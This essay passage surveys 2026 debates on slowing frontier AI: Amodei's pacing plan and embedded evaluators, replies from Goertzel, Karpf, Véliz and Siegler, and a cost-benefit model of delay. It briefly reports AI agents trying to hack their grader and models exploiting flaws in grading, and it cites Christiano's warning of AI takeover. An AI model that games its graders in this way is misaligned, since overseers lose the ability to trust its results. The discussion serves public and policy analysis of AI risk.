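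Neither government's opposition was complete. Later in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also issued an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators. A forecast of American policy based on Trump's remarks of 14 September would probably have missed both developments.

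### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his November essay, Amodei writes that the chance of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with some fixed chance of disaster. On this view, a probability of catastrophe is incomplete without an assumption about what people will do. Amodei can be very unsure what will happen and still be confident that some ways of building AI are safer than others.

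In 2023 he thought slowing down made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them for such faults was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He wants to slow down now because today's models have these faults and researchers can study them. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

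His plan seems unlikely to gain that year or two. He accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then overtake them. If that lead is six months, the democracies can gain only six months on their own. ABC News reports that some Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures. The rest would have to come from the third step, which is the hardest.

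Amodei thinks a modest agreement might be enough. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he says slowing AI's self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares this to the cold war treaties that capped the number of missiles. He acknowledges that compliance would be difficult to check. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one doing ordinary work.

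In November he proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing in general. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Goertzel on who can be trusted

Ben Goertzel, who argues that people can no more predict a superintelligence than animals can predict people, replied to Amodei two days after the first essay. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) agrees that developers are not being careful enough, that the risks are real and that much is uncertain. But he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism.

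Goertzel argues that evolution gave everyone both selfish and self-sacrificing motives, because competition between individuals favoured selfishness while competition between groups favoured sacrifice. In a small band of foragers, what was good for one person was usually good for the group, but in a society of millions the two often conflict, and people hide this from themselves with flattering stories about their motives. He concludes that evil can happen to any person, company or nation, usually in a struggle over limited resources, and says it has happened to him.

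If he is right, relying on the right people to control AGI is dangerous, because competition can change them. Coxon's account of Anthropic fits this well, since he describes people racing *because* they think they are the most careful. Concentrated control would then be a greater danger than fast progress, and a slowdown run by the leading companies could make their control permanent. Goertzel has long preferred open development by many people for similar reasons.

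However, the argument applies just as much to open-source developers, as Goertzel's remark about himself implies. They also compete for money and fame, and there would be more of them who could go wrong. Slowing down doesn't always concentrate power, either. Expensive licences would keep smaller companies out, but a speed limit on the most advanced models would give them time to catch up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Goertzel's suspicion of the companies but not his preference for open development as the remedy. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks regulation can change what the market rewards, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

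### Predictions that change what happens

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to the predictions themselves. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she argues that an executive who forecasts that his product will be the most important in history is selling something rather than seeking knowledge. People who believe him will buy the product and so help make the forecast true. She advises anyone who hears such a prediction to ask who benefits from it and what data support it. She also writes that people can prevent a predicted future by refusing it, as consumers did with an earlier generation of glasses that could record everything around them.

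Véliz is describing reflexive predictions, which change the future because people act on them. Some are self-fulfilling. In September 2021, British drivers heard that petrol stations might run short of fuel. They rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of stations ran out. Others are self-defeating. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam on a motorway, so many drivers may take other roads that the jam doesn't happen.

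Predictions about AI can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. If the American and Chinese governments both believe that whoever wins AI wins everything, each has a reason to race, even if both would be safer going slowly. A warning that AI may kill everyone can lead people to prevent it, as David Wood hopes his catastrophe stories will.

Véliz's argument is stronger against forecasts of rapid progress than against warnings of extinction, because believing that AI will kill everyone does not by itself make AI more lethal. She replies that a warning can contain a hidden demand, for instance when an executive frightens people into giving him power over the terrifying thing he is creating. That is a fair reason to be wary of Amodei, but it applies much less to Coxon, who had left Anthropic and was telling people not to trust it. Even when someone has a motive for giving a warning,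 the warning may still be true.

She wants companies to build a different kind of AI, which uses less energy, makes fewer things up and does not spy on people. She does not want AI to slow down, but her advice is about what to build, so someone could accept it together with Amodei's advice about speed.

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can sometimes allow for it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that if the public's reaction is known and changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication. In an invented example, a disaster has a 15% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 15% would lower the chance to 7.5% and make the forecast wrong, but a forecast of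 10% would be correct because it would lower the chance to 10%.

A forecast that overstates the danger can leave people safer than an accurate one, because they take more precautions. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about being accurate therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and an audience that suspects this has a reason to discount what she says. With AI, nobody knows how strongly the public and governments will react to a given figure, so even an honest forecaster could not find one that would still be correct after they reacted to it.

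### What insiders know

M. G. Siegler, who writes about technology at Spyglass, thinks no one knows whether AI will end humanity, least of all the people who proclaim that it will. In *AI's "No Fate" Future*, Siegler (2026) observes that many of the worried researchers have ties to the Rationalists, a movement that feared AI long before today's systems existed. These researchers went into the field hoping to prevent a disaster. If worried people choose to work at AI companies, worry will be common there whether or not the danger is real.

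Siegler applies the same test to the sceptics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls the fears "bullshit", but this is unsurprising because he has long believed that language models are too rudimentary to lead to AGI. Siegler doesn't claim that either side is wrong.

Self-selection is a good reason to give less weight to the number of worried employees, but not to their arguments, some of which other people can check. Siegler also writes that the alarming accounts come largely from junior staff, whereas Marks says that concern rises with seniority. Siegler hopes that "nobody knows" will calm people down, but not knowing whether a bridge is safe is no reason to feel calm while crossing it. He seems to recognise this, since he writes that self-improving AI could turn out badly or fine, and then asks whether that is worth the risk.

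Two senior researchers repeated the warning in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

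Siegler's point about bias applies to them too, but Christiano gives a cause that researchers can look for in experiments. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grader are an example of the behaviour he fears, though one incident cannot show how often it will occur or whether it will lead to a takeover. Hinton admits ignorance, but unlike Siegler he treats it as a reason for alarm, because he is talking about how to control the system as well as what will happen.

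### When slowing down is worth the cost

A simple calculation helps to explain why people who all admit to being uncertain give opposite advice. Suppose that slowing down costs *C* and a catastrophe would cost *L*. The probability of catastrophe without a slowdown is *p*, and slowing down removes a fraction *f* of that probability. Slowing down then pays if

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

The threshold is *C* / (*f* × *L*), the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. If *C* is 1, *L* is 1,000 and *f* is 0.1, the threshold is 1%.

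| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit of slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 3% | 3 | +2 |
| 10% | 10 | +9 |

Two experts who put *p* at 0.3% and 3% would reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else. The actual gap in the 2022 tournament was nearly as wide, with superforecasters giving a median chance of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and AI experts giving 3%. Hubinger's figure and almost any reading of Christiano's "high risk" are far above this threshold, so neither of them would need a more exact number to decide, although both would if the threshold were 10%.

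Slowing down could delay cures for diseases as well as reduce profits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the delay led to 8 million deaths, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, *L* would be 1,000 times *C*, as in the table. Counting future generations would make *L* much larger and the threshold much lower.

The fraction *f* matters as much as *p*. If slowing down removes only 1% of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%, and if it removes half, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is a claim about *f*. The objection that rivals would catch up is also about *f*, because it would make *f* close to zero. Yet the best-known surveys and tournaments have concentrated on *p*. Altman wrote that pacing has significant costs but "will be well worth" them. He may be right,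 but he did not say how much risk he expects it to remove.

### New dangers and new information

Slowing down may also create risks. If it adds a probability *g* of some other disaster that would cost *M*, it pays only if

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C* + *g* × *M*

The other disaster might be a dictatorship getting ahead in AI, which Amodei fears could result from slowing too much, or the permanent concentration of power that worries Goertzel. Suppose *M* is also 1,000. If slowing down adds a 0.2% chance of this disaster, the right-hand side rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold for *p* from 1% to 3%. If it adds a 1% chance, the threshold is 11%. A very small added risk can therefore reverse the decision, and *g* is at least as hard to estimate as *p*. Someone who dismisses warnings of extinction because nobody can know the future should be equally doubtful of confident claims that China will win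 if America slows down.

However, delay can be worthwhile because of what people learn during it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI is the dangerous kind, which has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 95% chance that it poses no danger. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, below the 1% threshold. A drastic remedy would cost 20 and remove 80% of the risk. Applying it without knowing which kind of AI exists would save 4 on average, far less than the 20 it costs.

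Now suppose that slowing down loses 1 unit of value and reveals whether AI is dangerous. In the 5% of cases where it is, the remedy prevents a loss of 80 and causes a loss of 20, a net gain of 60. The average gain is 5% of 60, or 3, which leaves 2 after subtracting the loss from the slowdown. Slowing down is then worthwhile at a probability that seemed too low to justify it, even though the delay itself makes nobody safer.

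In the 1970s, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to delay an irreversible step. Applied to AI, this reasoning favors caution, because a company that moves too slowly can speed up later, but nobody can reverse human extinction. The reasoning is weaker if a rival could use its lead to take lasting control, because falling behind would then be permanent too.

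Information is also worth slowing down for only if it arrives in time and can change what people do. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that researchers would have learned very little from a slowdown in 2023 but would learn much more from one now. The adversarial collaboration described earlier is less encouraging, because its participants expected that even answering their best question would do very little to narrow their disagreement. Today's incidents may be more persuasive, but people who disagree about superintelligence could still interpret them differently.

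Embedded evaluators could provide some of this information without any slowdown. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. In some countries, government supervisors already work alongside bank staff. OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators, and by November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Someone who puts *p* at 0.3% and someone who puts it at 10% could both support this step, since it sacrifices much less than slowing down and might show that one of them is wrong.
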